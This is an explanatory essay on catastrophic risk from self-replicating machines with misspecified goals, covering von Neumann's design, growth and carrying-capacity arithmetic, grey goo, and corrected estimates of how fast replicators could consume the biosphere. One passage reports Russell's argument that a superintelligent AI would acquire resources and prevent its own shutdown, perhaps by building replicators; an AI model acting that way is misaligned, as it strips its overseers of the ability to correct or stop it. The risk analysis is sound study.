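# Self-replicating machines with misspecified objectives as a catastrophic risk

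## What a self-replicating machine is and how its goal can be wrong

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds working copies of itself, each able to do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s. Engineers have since proposed them for jobs that look too big to do any other way. For example, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes work towards a replicator that would use lunar rock to build up industry on the Moon.

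Self-replicating machines are attractive because their numbers can grow, and worrying for the same reason. If one could run and copy itself using common materials, and its goal or stopping rule were wrong, it could in theory do more harm than visible armed robots. How seriously to take this risk depends first on how the machine works and what it needs.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's design for a self-replicating machine stores the machine's plan on a separate tape. The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions for building the new machine and once as something to copy. Because the tape is copied, the plan doesn't have to contain a plan of itself, which would have to contain another plan, and so on. A machine can therefore build its own equal, even though some makers, such as lathes, are more complicated than the parts they produce.

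*From Idea to Reality*, a history of the self-reproducing machines of the mid-twentieth century, lists the working parts as a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. With the tape, they go through these steps:

1. The constructor reads the description on the tape and builds the machine it describes.
2. The copier duplicates the tape, symbol by symbol, without acting on what the symbols mean.
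3. The controller switches the other two on in turn, attaches the new tape to the new machine and lets the pair go.
4. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller together, the new pair is a second complete replicator and can begin at step 1.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, expresses the same idea in symbols, where d_X is the description of any machine X. The constructor A builds X from its description, (A, d_X) → X, and the copier B copies the description, (B, d_X) → d_X. Joining A and B under a controller gives a machine D that produces X with its own description attached, (D, d_X) → (X, d_X). If X is D itself, then D produces a copy of itself with its description, (D, d_D) → (D, d_D), and the original remains.

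Neither the constructor nor the copier can self-replicate alone. A constructor given its own description builds a second constructor, but the second has no description and so can't build another. The copier will copy any tape, but it does all the work, as a photocopier does with a page. Doubrovinski wants a definition that separates such cases from self-replication, and part of the proposed test is to remove the machine and see whether the copying stops. The definition also rules out a grid in which each cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, since that pattern spreads but builds nothing.

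Because a machine builds its offspring from its description, a change to the description passes to all its descendants, which bears directly on safety. Damage to the machine's body affects only that machine.

### What the machine needs from outside

Von Neumann's first design assumed a machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts and ignored its need for fuel. Real machines have to obtain both parts and fuel. A replicator's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself, and closure is a major difference between harmless systems and dangerous ones.

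Autoproductive systems, at the low end, are equipment that people can use to duplicate that same equipment with substantial outside help. In a well-stocked machine shop, for example, the lathes and mills can make the parts for more lathes and mills, but people have to order the steel, read the drawings and assemble the parts.

Other systems do copy themselves, but only in surroundings that someone has prepared. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms assemble more tiny robotic arms. The number of arms grows exponentially while supplies last. But the parts come from a lithography process, and the power and the computer signals that coordinate the arms come from outside. The arms stop if the signal is cut, which helps explain why Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement very "inherently safe".

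A free-range replicator finds its own materials and energy in an unprepared environment and copies itself there, as bacteria do. Ellery's lunar machine would be a borderline case. It would mine ordinary lunar rock, but Ellery has also explored making it depend on centrally issued supplies, so that an operator could stop reproduction by withholding them. Ellery concedes that this safeguard would not work for a replicating probe on its way to another star.

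### How replicators multiply, and why they stop

Suppose a population of replicators starts with mass M₀ and doubles every T seconds, hours or days. After time t its mass is

M(t) = M₀ · 2^(t/T).

T is the doubling time. The other common way to write the law uses the constant e, about 2.718:

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ).

The two formulas describe the same curve when T = τ ln 2, or about 0.69 τ. Freitas (2000) explains in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which calculates how fast replicators could consume the biosphere, that the choice of formula depends on how the machines work. If τ is the time a machine needs to produce its own mass in new machinery, the formula with e holds when every new component starts working as soon as it is made. If each unit has to be complete before it starts working, the population only doubles in each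 period τ, and the formula with 2 applies with T = τ.

Suppose one gram of replicators takes a day to build another gram. If new units start work only when complete, there are 2 grams after one day, about a kilogram after ten days, about a tonne after twenty and about a thousand tonnes after thirty. If each component starts work as soon as it is made, the mass doubles about every 16.6 hours instead of every 24 and reaches 22 kilograms by day ten. In both cases, half of the final mass appears during the last doubling.

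No population grows exponentially forever. According to Freitas and Merkle, exponential growth requires abundant material, energy and information, somewhere to put the waste, room to place and move new machines, and a low enough rate of loss. If any of these is missing, growth slows or stops.

Bacteria in a flask show the usual course. Jun, Si and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology*, describe a typical culture of *E. coli*. At first the cells adjust to their new medium and the culture hardly grows. Then total cell mass rises exponentially, until the cells have consumed the nutrient and the curve goes flat. A standard model of the slowdown is the logistic equation,

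dN/dt = R · N · (1 − N/K),

where N is the number of replicators, R is the rate at which they would multiply with nothing in the way, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest number the environment can support. While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K the bracket falls to zero.

Self-replicating machines can run out of space well before they run out of raw materials. If square machines stand edge to edge on flat ground, each mining the ground beneath it, a machine with neighbours on all four sides has nowhere to put a copy. Doubling stops after four generations, and from then on only machines at the edge of the colony can reproduce. For one such layout, Freitas and Merkle give the population after n generations as 2n² − 6n + 8. At n = 10 that is 148 machines, compared with 1,024 under unrestricted doubling. Starting colonies at many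 separate sites delays the slowdown, but each colony eventually fills in.

These limits are real, but the damage a replicator could do depends on how large K is. In a flask, K depends on the amount of broth. For a free-range replicator that could feed on any living matter, K would depend on the whole biosphere, and a shortage of food would slow the machines only after most of the damage was done. Living matter is also an unusually good feedstock (the material a replicator turns into copies) because, as Freitas points out, almost no other natural material offers both carbon for building and energy for running the machine. Ordinary rock, for example, contains little usable energy.

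### Wrong goals without malice

A self-replicating machine's objective is whatever its description and controls make it do, including what it gathers, what it builds and when it stops. The machine does not need to want anything to have an objective in this sense. An objective is misspecified if it has a goal, limit or stopping rule that, when followed exactly, produces something the designers did not want. Some very simple faults would be enough to cause this.

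The simplest way for the goal to be wrong is to have no stopping rule. Von Neumann's scheme has none, and as Doubrovinski notes, the number of machines in it grows without bound. A designer who wants a finite population has to add a limit. Ellery proposes one modelled on the telomere, the cap on a chromosome that gets shorter each time a cell divides. Each machine's memory would include a tail of blank memory cells, and the machine would physically remove one before each round of copying. Reproduction would stop when the tail ran out. If every machine makes two offspring per generation and the parents keep reproducing, the population after i generations is 3^i, so a tail of 13 cells caps it at about 1.6 million. If the tail were mistakenly given 30 cells instead of 13, the cap would be about 200 trillion, even if the rest of the machine worked as designed.

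A replicator's goal can also be wrong because its feedstock is defined too broadly. Suppose engineers design a replicator to clean up oil spills and specify its feedstock as carbon-rich material. They mean the oil, but living things are about 23 per cent carbon by weight, on Freitas's figure, so a machine that began consuming the reeds in a salt marsh would be working as specified.

Finally, a copying error can remove a limit that the designers got right. Most random changes to a machine's description produce a machine that does not work and so cannot copy itself. But if a change disables only the counter, the altered machine still works, its offspring inherit the change, and they keep multiplying after the other machines have stopped. In this case the designers' objective was sound and only the descendants' copy of it is wrong, but the descendants follow that copy as exactly as they would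 have followed the original.

Ellery treats this as a serious weakness in the counter. He expects the mechanism to be reliable when each machine produces one offspring per generation. Two offspring need an extra counting loop, and a fault in that loop could set off uncontrolled replication. Ellery compares this with cancer, in which cells typically reactivate an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. He proposes additional safeguards. Error-correcting codes would protect the stored description, and if a machine began a third copy, a dormant computer virus would disable it by overwriting the settings of its control networks. All this is still design work, and by 2022 Ellery's group had printed electric motors but no active computing devices.

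None of these faults needs malice, and none needs intelligence. A machine with no more sense than a bacterium could have all of them.

The wrong goal could also belong to a capable AI system that builds replicators, even if the replicators work exactly as designed. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that people cannot specify a machine's objective completely and correctly. He also argues that a superintelligent system would acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown whatever its objective, because it could achieve little without resources and nothing once it was off. Such a system might well build replicators, since they turn matter into equipment quickly.

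A faulty replicator and a designer with bad goals need different defences. A generation counter or a withheld ingredient might contain a replicator that is merely faulty, but it would do little against a designer that could foresee the safeguard and leave it out. And even if an AI system has good goals, somebody else could still build a mindless replicator with the wrong number in its counter.

### Grey goo, hard to see and easy to picture

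The best-known story about a runaway replicator comes from molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules in exact positions. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen, outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might start this, a view he revised in 2004. The scenario is called grey goo, although Drexler noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to show that something able to obliterate life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. Freitas prefers the term ecophagy, meaning the consumption of the biosphere by replicators.

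A conspicuous hazard is a danger that people can readily see while it is developing, such as an armed robot in the street. In a grey goo scenario, a scattering of machines the size of bacteria would be invisible to the naked eye, though Freitas argues that anyone monitoring for their waste heat could detect them.

Vividness, by contrast, is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a description is. Descriptions of grey goo are very vivid. University of Toronto Magazine recounts how science-fiction writers took up the idea. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of tiny flying robots infect people and melt them. Ellery regards the underlying danger as real but thinks the perceived threat is "magnified out of all proportion".

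Psychologists use the term availability heuristic for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An invisible danger may still come to mind easily if a novelist has described it well, so the invisibility of replicators doesn't by itself explain why people would neglect them and fear killer robots instead. If people do overlook some hazard of this kind, it is more likely to be one that is both hard to see and dull to describe, such as an error in a feedstock specification.

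## Why a replicator could be more dangerous than visible robots

One armed robot can do only so much harm, and anyone who wants to do more has to build more robots. A replicator removes that limit by copying itself. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared replicators with explosives in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000): "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many."

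Plenty of things multiply without causing a catastrophe, though, yeast among them. To get from multiplication to a danger worse than armed robots, the argument needs six premises:

1. A replicator can multiply without a factory.
2. It can live on common feedstock.
3. It can do great harm without a hostile aim.
4. People may not detect it until late.
5. It has no central point where anyone could switch it off.
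6. It harms everything it can use as feedstock.

A replicator that met all six conditions could well be more dangerous than a robot army. But engineers could build replicators that meet few of those conditions, and some robots meet several.

### What the premises depend on

A replicator could do without the large factories needed to mass-produce robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that making a million humanoid robots a year would take 4,000 to 12,000 workers and about 11 million square feet of floor space, roughly two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also take twice the world's present output of the two scarcest kinds of precision reducer, the gearing that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Such plants take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. An enemy could bomb them,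 a government could close them, and a supplier could stop sending the gears. Simpler weapons need less. After Russia invaded Ukraine, production of small piloted drones began in artisan workshops and rose to more than two million a year.

A free-range replicator avoids a factory's weak points only by carrying its own factory. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, a specialist in the risks of molecular manufacturing, says that grey goo would need a miniature mobile factory, a miniature feedstock processor, an efficient computer and a system for harvesting materials. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003), a press release from the group that Phoenix co-founded, adds that such a machine would replicate inefficiently. A machine that carries more equipment has more to copy, so doing without an external factory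 probably lengthens its doubling time.

A replicator's feedstock is also a design choice. Nuclear weapons were hard to make partly because their raw materials were rare, and Joy worried that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. That worry applies only to replicators that can copy themselves from common materials. Freitas and Merkle describe a "vitamin architecture", in which a replicator cannot make some essential ingredient and people have to supply it. They argue that this method and control by outside signals leave almost no possibility of replication outside a highly artificial setting.

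However, a replicator could find plenty of food without eating the whole biosphere. Freitas suggests that the highest near-term risk could come from simple machines that feed on one uniform, energy-rich material that also spreads them. His main example is tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, since vehicles would carry the machines from road to road. He estimates that the world has about 150 billion kilograms of tyres and about 30 trillion kilograms of road asphalt.

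Neither a replicator nor an armed robot needs a hostile aim to be dangerous. Russell, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, calls the idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly". He takes more seriously the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people should make certain a machine's purpose is one they really want. That warning applies to a robot army as well as a replicator. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, include a wrong command to a robotic army among their routes to global catastrophe. But the lack of malice does make a replicator harder to deter, because threats that may restrain a government that owns robots cannot restrain a machine with an error in its feedstock specification.

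How soon people would detect a replicator depends on its size, its doubling time and who is looking. Suppose monitors can notice a colony once it weighs a tonne. If the colony starts at one gram and doubles daily, they notice it on day 20 and have about 17 more days before it weighs as much as a million 100 kg robots. If it doubles every 20 minutes, close to the pace of the fastest-growing bacteria, they have less than six hours.

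Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring could probably give early warning of every scenario he examined. Ray Kurzweil's essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* considers a harder case, in which replicators spread thinly through the world's living matter before they start to destroy it. They would not have to advance from a single place, so defences would have to detect stealthy replication even at very low concentrations. Freitas's conclusion also assumes that people would be watching, which they might not be.

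Whether people could switch off a replicator depends on its design. Machines that need an outside signal stop when the signal stops, but people have to destroy machines that carry their own instructions, and any survivors can keep multiplying. Suppose a campaign destroys 99.9 per cent of a population that doubles daily. The survivors make up the loss in ten days. The same campaign against a million armed robots would leave a thousand, and that number would not grow until somebody built replacements. Robots may not have a working off switch either. Russell writes in Scientific American that his argument about shutdown applies even to a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee.

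How far the harm spreads depends on what the replicator consumes. Vold and Harris (2021) explain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that a hazard can directly cause human extinction only if it can reach everyone. A replicator that consumed any living tissue might be able to do that. One that consumed only tyres would not, but it could strand the lorries that take food to cities, leaving people hungry even if they had never come near a replicator.

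### One gram against a factory

Take a factory that makes a million robots a year, each weighing 100 kg. Its annual output weighs 10⁸ kg, or 100,000 tonnes. Now take one gram of replicators, or 10⁻³ kg, with all the feedstock they can use. The number of doublings they need to reach the same mass is

n = log₂(10⁸ / 10⁻³) = log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 36.5.

The gram therefore catches up after about 37 doublings, however long each one takes.

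| Doubling time | Time for one gram to reach 10⁸ kg |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | about 12 hours |
| 1 day | about 37 days |
| 1 week | a little over 8 months |
| 1 year | about 37 years |

The factory keeps working in the meantime, but in 37 days it makes only about a tenth of its annual output. Replicators that double daily therefore overtake its running total sooner, after about 33 days. Replicators that double yearly take about 42 years, because the factory has made 42 million robots by then. The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time, since beginning with a kilogram instead of a gram saves only ten doublings.

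A replicator that doubles every year grows more slowly than ordinary industry at its fastest. Denain and Rivière found that US tank production in the Second World War reached a growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, which means it doubled in less than six months without any self-replication. But that growth lasted only a few years, and production fell sharply once demand disappeared, whereas a replicator would not need demand to keep growing.

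The supply of feedstock limits how far replicators can multiply. If the world holds only enough of some essential ingredient for a tonne of replicators, growth stops after 20 doublings, when their total mass is one hundred-thousandth of the factory's annual output. A machine that could turn all the world's tyre rubber into copies of itself would reach a total mass about 1,500 times the factory's annual output.

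Comparing the two by mass, however, overstates the danger of replicators. A million armed robots could fight a war, while the same mass of replicators would be about one fifty-millionth of Freitas's estimate for the mass of all living things. They would need another 19 doublings to reach one per cent, and waste heat would probably slow the fastest machines well before then.

### Visible machines can copy themselves too

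The example compares something small that copies itself with something large that does not. Small size and self-replication are separate properties, and a hazard can have one without the other.

| | Does not copy itself | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | Armed robots | Factories of robots that build more robots and more factories |
| **Hard to see** | Tiny weapons that a factory has to make | Grey goo, or a pathogen |

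Turchin and Denkenberger mention catastrophes from several parts of this table, including swarms of cheap military drones and billions of tiny robots created by terrorists. The growth calculation applies to everything in the right-hand column, visible or not.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if AI systems and robots did all the work, including making robots. Such an economy shows how a visible replicator might operate. No single machine in it has to copy itself, because the economy copies itself as a whole, with steelworks, chip plants and power stations all contributing to the next round. In replicator terms, the economy has nearly full closure even though none of its machines does.

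Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment each held. From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. This is another of von Neumann's ideas, and *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series on the same subject, calls it the von Neumann growth rate. Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times more expensive would barely change the result.

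Energy is a tighter constraint. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including all the inputs from other industries. The industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow, and with current technology that industry is energy production. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years than every year at today's costs.

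All this assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and can therefore run machinery, but no other new technology. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, discusses a case for much faster growth, with doubling times of a week. It divides the process into three phases, in which AI systems first direct human labour, then autonomous replicators take over, and finally atomically precise manufacturing (another name for molecular manufacturing) arrives. If this order is right, the world will have to deal with visible replicators before invisible ones.

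Visible replicators also have a head start because they start from existing industry. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 16 million drones in 2025. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to a million takes only six doublings, compared with 37 for the gram. But Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

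Detecting such an economy early would do little to ensure that anyone stopped it. Many of the people watching the factories go up would want more of them. Binder argues that a country that banned the robots would lose ground to any country that allowed them, and that the profits would be a permanent temptation. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much, and its products could include weapons.

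A robot economy is less frightening than grey goo in one respect, because it consumes mostly ore and energy and so does not destroy living things just by gathering raw materials. Much of the danger would come from what its owners, or the AI systems running it, decided to build.

### Why an army might prefer weapons that do not copy themselves

Phoenix and Drexler, who were among the people who took molecular manufacturing most seriously, thought that grey goo was the wrong thing to worry about. They argued in 2004 that weapons that do not copy themselves would be easier to build than free-range replicators and more likely to attract investment. This makes military sense, because the equipment a replicator carries for feeding and reproducing does not help it work as a weapon.

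Phoenix told GiveWell that grey goo would serve no practical purpose. He was more concerned about mosquito-like machines that could administer a deadly substance, and about objects that could alter a local climate by concentrating sunlight. The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* quotes him predicting an arms race with weapons "much more rapidly destructive than gray goo". He argued that these weapons would also be more controllable, so people would find it easier to justify using them.

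GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* supports part of this case, concluding that the technology would probably make new weapons substantially easier to develop and that a very small manufacturing base could produce them quickly and cheaply in large numbers. In *Nanotechnology*, Snodin (2021) also expects that a mature form of the technology could enable highly destructive weapons, but does not regard present-day nanotechnology as a global catastrophic risk.

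Phoenix and Drexler are probably right that a purpose-built weapon would do more damage than a single replicator, but total harm also depends on the number of machines. Suppose that one weapon does a thousand times as much damage as one replicator, and that there are equal numbers of each at the start. The replicators would make up the difference after ten doublings. That would take ten days if they double every day, but ten years, long enough for the weapons to win most wars, if they double every year.

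A good reply is that weapons do not have to copy themselves if their factories do. Phoenix calculates that one factory that copied itself daily would become a billion within a month. If each then made ten mosquito-sized weapons, there would be more than one weapon for every person alive. Such an arsenal might be able to reach everyone, which is Vold and Harris's test for a direct risk of extinction.

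Even so, the harm from weapons made by self-copying factories could be easier to end than the harm from free-range replicators. The tabletop factory in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's proposals uses only preprocessed chemicals, which somebody has to supply. If the suppliers surrender, die or change their minds, production stops. A free-range replicator keeps going until it runs out of feedstock or something destroys it. That gives militaries a strong reason not to build one, but if somebody did, they might have no way to stop it. Phoenix himself says in The Kurzweil Library that dangerous grey goo would surely be harder to stop than the people who might release it. A fully automated economy like Binder's would be more like a free-range replicator, because its robots would also mine and process the raw materials.

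The objection is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that armies will build grey goo than to dismiss it as a worst case. It also applies only to builders with practical aims. Joy was most afraid of individuals and small groups, some of whom might not care whether a weapon was controllable. Phoenix doubts that grey goo would be useful, but he thinks someone will probably try to make it eventually.

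### Worst case and expected harm

The six premises are all about severity, which is how much harm a hazard would do if it happened. Expected harm is severity multiplied by the probability that the hazard happens, so the most severe hazard on a list may not be the one most worth worrying about.

Suppose, for illustration, that robot weapons have a one in ten chance of killing ten million people this century, and that a runaway replicator has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion. The replicator catastrophe would kill 800 times as many people if it happened. But the robots' expected death toll is a million, which is 125 times the replicator's 8,000. The expected tolls would be equal if the replicator's probability were one in 8,000.

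Nobody knows whether the real probability is above or below such a threshold. Vold and Harris point out that events of this kind are unprecedented, so estimates of their likelihood are subjective and nobody can check them against a record. GiveWell was highly uncertain whether anyone could make grey goo at all. The threshold also depends on whether the loss includes people who would never be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risks partly by their effect on all, or almost all, future generations. If those generations count, a replicator that killed everyone could have the greater expected harm at a probability far below one in 8,000.

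## Calculations of how fast a replicator could consume the biosphere

In April 2000, the same month as Joy's essay, Freitas published the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. He first assumed that nothing slowed the replicators down, then added obstacles such as distance, scarce chemical elements and waste heat. His main result is that replicators that kept global warming to about 4°C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Most of the paper's arithmetic holds up well, but a modern estimate of the amount of living matter reduces the 20 months to a few weeks.

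### Two hours with nothing in the way

Freitas's smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg, close to the mass of the smallest cells that can live independently. He estimates that it might build its own mass in τ = 100 seconds. If all the carbon in living things became replicators, their final mass would be about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg. With continuous exponential growth, the time to get there is

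t = τ · ln(M/M₀) = 100 × ln(1.2×10¹⁵ / 1.7×10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 100 × 75.6 ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, the population needs 109 doublings, which take about three hours.

The calculated time depends almost entirely on τ, the time a replicator takes to copy itself. Drexler calculated that a general-purpose molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. With that value of τ, replicators would consume the biosphere in 21 hours. With τ = 1 second, they would take 76 seconds, though Freitas thinks a machine probably couldn't replicate that fast.

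The size of the biosphere hardly affects the calculated time at this stage. Freitas assumed that living things contain 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies and gives half that, 550 billion tonnes, with an estimated uncertainty of a factor of 1.7. Halving the biosphere shortens the calculated time by 100 × ln 2, or 69 seconds. An error of a factor of a hundred in Freitas's figure would change it by less than eight minutes.

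These calculations are not evidence that such a machine can exist. The 100-second figure is roughly the number of atoms in the machine divided by the speed of its assembly arm, and nobody has built either. By the same formula, the descendants of a bacterium that weighed 10⁻¹⁵ kg and divided every 20 minutes would match Freitas's final mass in about 33 hours, yet bacteria have not done this in billions of years. The two hours is therefore a minimum, and a realistic estimate has to account for what would slow or stop replication.

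### Distance, scarce elements and regrowth

Replicators have to reach their food. If they start from N evenly spaced sites and travel at speed v, Freitas's estimate of the time they need to cover the Earth is

t = √(4πR²/N) / v,

where R is the Earth's radius. For one site and a speed of 10 metres per second, about the average speed of the wind, this gives 26 days, which Freitas rounds to 30. The real time would be longer, because wind doesn't blow steadily outwards from one place.

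The time needed to spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of release sites. It falls to about six hours with 10,000 sites and to 40 minutes with a million. By the same formula, spreading would take no longer than the two hours of growth only if there were at least about 90,000 sites. The two-hour figure therefore describes a planned worldwide release. Replicators that escaped from one laboratory, if that could happen at all, would need weeks.

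Replicators might also run short of particular elements. Freitas compared the composition of several published designs for molecular machine parts with that of the human body and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the worst match, making up between 3.7 and 8 per cent of the designs but only 0.2 per cent of the body. Freitas estimates that waiting for enough sulphur could make τ up to 41 times longer, which would turn two hours into about three and a half days.

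Freitas treats the sulphur shortage as a delay, but it could also cap the population. Unless the machines got more sulphur from soil or rock, they would use up the biosphere's supply at between a tenth and a quarter of the mass they would otherwise reach. The shortage would also make each copy more destructive, because a machine that is 8 per cent sulphur has to take apart about 40 kg of living matter to make 1 kg of copies. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on early designs that engineers might change.

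Oxygen would not run out, because burning a mass of sugar equal to the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

Plant regrowth matters only if the replicators are slow. Freitas estimates that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. Even at 10 per cent a year, consuming the biosphere would take ten years.

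### Waste heat

Heat is a tighter limit. Drexler estimated that molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product if its designers made no special effort to save energy. A kilogram of replicators that copied itself every 100 seconds would therefore give off about a megawatt of heat.

The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. In Freitas's model, the power that replicators can release while the surface stays at temperature T, in kelvins, is

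P = 2.8×10⁷ · T⁴ − 1.75×10¹⁷ watts.

The first term is the heat the planet radiates, and the second is the heat it receives from the Sun. They balance at about 281 K. At 285 K, 4°C warmer, P is about 10¹⁶ watts.

Replicators with τ = 100 seconds would reach that power after about an hour and 47 minutes, when they weighed ten million tonnes. Continued exponential growth would heat the planet further. Without that extra heating, they could add mass only at a steady rate, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

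Freitas takes the heat released to be 100 MJ for each of the 5×10¹⁵ kg of living matter on Earth, or 5×10²³ joules in all. The time needed is then

t = 5×10²³ J / 10¹⁶ W = 5×10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months. Freitas gets 20 because he doesn't round the power up. He also describes this as the time for the last doubling alone, and elsewhere doubles such figures to cover the earlier ones, which would make it 40 months. But 5×10²³ joules is already his allowance for the entire biosphere, so it makes more sense to read the 20 months as the total.

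Two papers on the waste heat of growing civilisations can be used to check the figure of 10¹⁶ watts. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) calculate that 1.2×10¹⁶ watts would warm the Earth by about 7°C. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) give a formula that includes the greenhouse effect and yields nearly 6°C for 10¹⁶ watts. To stay within 4°C, replicators could release only about 7×10¹⁵ watts, which would lengthen Freitas's 20 months to about 28. Freitas made a similar correction himself, adding about 40 per cent. The true limit may be even lower, because Balbi and Lingam's formula gave 0.36°C of warming when tested against climate simulations of industrial regions that gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

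All these models treat the Earth as a ball with a single temperature. In principle, the oceans could absorb the heat of a burning biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the replicators would be sitting on plants, nearly all of which grow on land. Freitas calculates that if none of the heat escaped from the machines and their food, they would warm by about 5,000°C. The actual warming would fall between these extremes, depending on winds and currents that he left for others to model. Spread over the land alone, 10¹⁶ watts is about 67 watts per square metre, more than three times the average over the whole globe.

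### Why 20 months is too long

Drexler's figure of 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished product, but Freitas multiplies it by the mass of all living matter, only 23 per cent of which becomes product. Multiplying by the mass of the replicators alone reduces the heat to 1.2×10²³ joules and the time to about four months.

The larger figure also requires more energy than the biosphere contains. Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of that figure. Replicators could get the rest from sunlight, but the land and sea absorb most of that sunlight anyway, and Balbi and Lingam show that collecting solar energy warms a planet only to the extent that the collectors are darker than the surface they cover. Freitas estimates that machines could harvest at most 6×10¹⁵ watts from sunlight over all the world's land, so collecting the missing 4×10²³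 joules would take about two years. Energy supply would therefore limit machines this wasteful before heat disposal did.

Even 10²³ joules is too high an estimate of the energy in the biosphere, because Freitas multiplied the energy in a kilogram of wood by the mass of living things including their water. Bar-On and colleagues give the dry mass of living matter as about twice its carbon, which comes to 1.1×10¹⁵ kg. At 19 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's figure for wood, the biosphere holds only about 2×10²² joules. A planet 4°C warmer could radiate that much additional heat into space in 24 days.

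| Assumption | Heat released | Time at 10¹⁶ W |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ per kg of living matter (Freitas) | 5×10²³ J | about 20 months |
| 100 MJ per kg of replicators | 1.2×10²³ J | about 4 months |
| Burning the biosphere, Freitas's estimate | 10²³ J | just under 4 months |
| Burning the biosphere, current estimate of its dry mass | 2×10²² J | 24 days |
| 10 MJ per kg of replicators, current estimate of carbon | 5.5×10²¹ J | about 6 days |

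The greenhouse correction lengthens each of these times by roughly 40 per cent, so 24 days becomes about five weeks. If replicators ran on living matter and kept the warming to 4°C, heat alone could delay them by about that long at most. To release more than 2×10²² joules, they would need another energy source.

More efficient machines could replicate faster. Freitas chose 100 MJ partly because he doubted that early designs would do much better than enzymes, and he calculates that plants take in about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. But Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. At that level the heat would take less than two hours to disperse and would hardly slow the replicators.

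*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) examines whether astronomers could recognise a planet that replicators had consumed, perhaps by the way its dunes of tiny machines brightened when lit from straight ahead. It cites Freitas for the claim that replicators could convert a quarter of the biomass in as little as "a few weeks", rather than for his figure of 20 months. With his energy figures, that speed would raise the average surface temperature to between about 50°C and the boiling point of water. With the smaller energy budget, it would cause only about 4°C of warming.

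### On the sea floor, in the air and on rock

Freitas also considered replicators that would grow on nonliving matter and destroy the biosphere afterwards or as a side effect. He concluded that early detection looked feasible for all of them, though the evidence for this is uneven.

The sea floor and the water above it hold far more carbon than living things do, much of it in frozen methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. Replicators might multiply there unseen and then come ashore. But combining methane with carbon dioxide yields only about 0.5 MJ for each kilogram of carbon, while Freitas assumes his machines would need 100 MJ. Without another source of energy, they would grow slowly.

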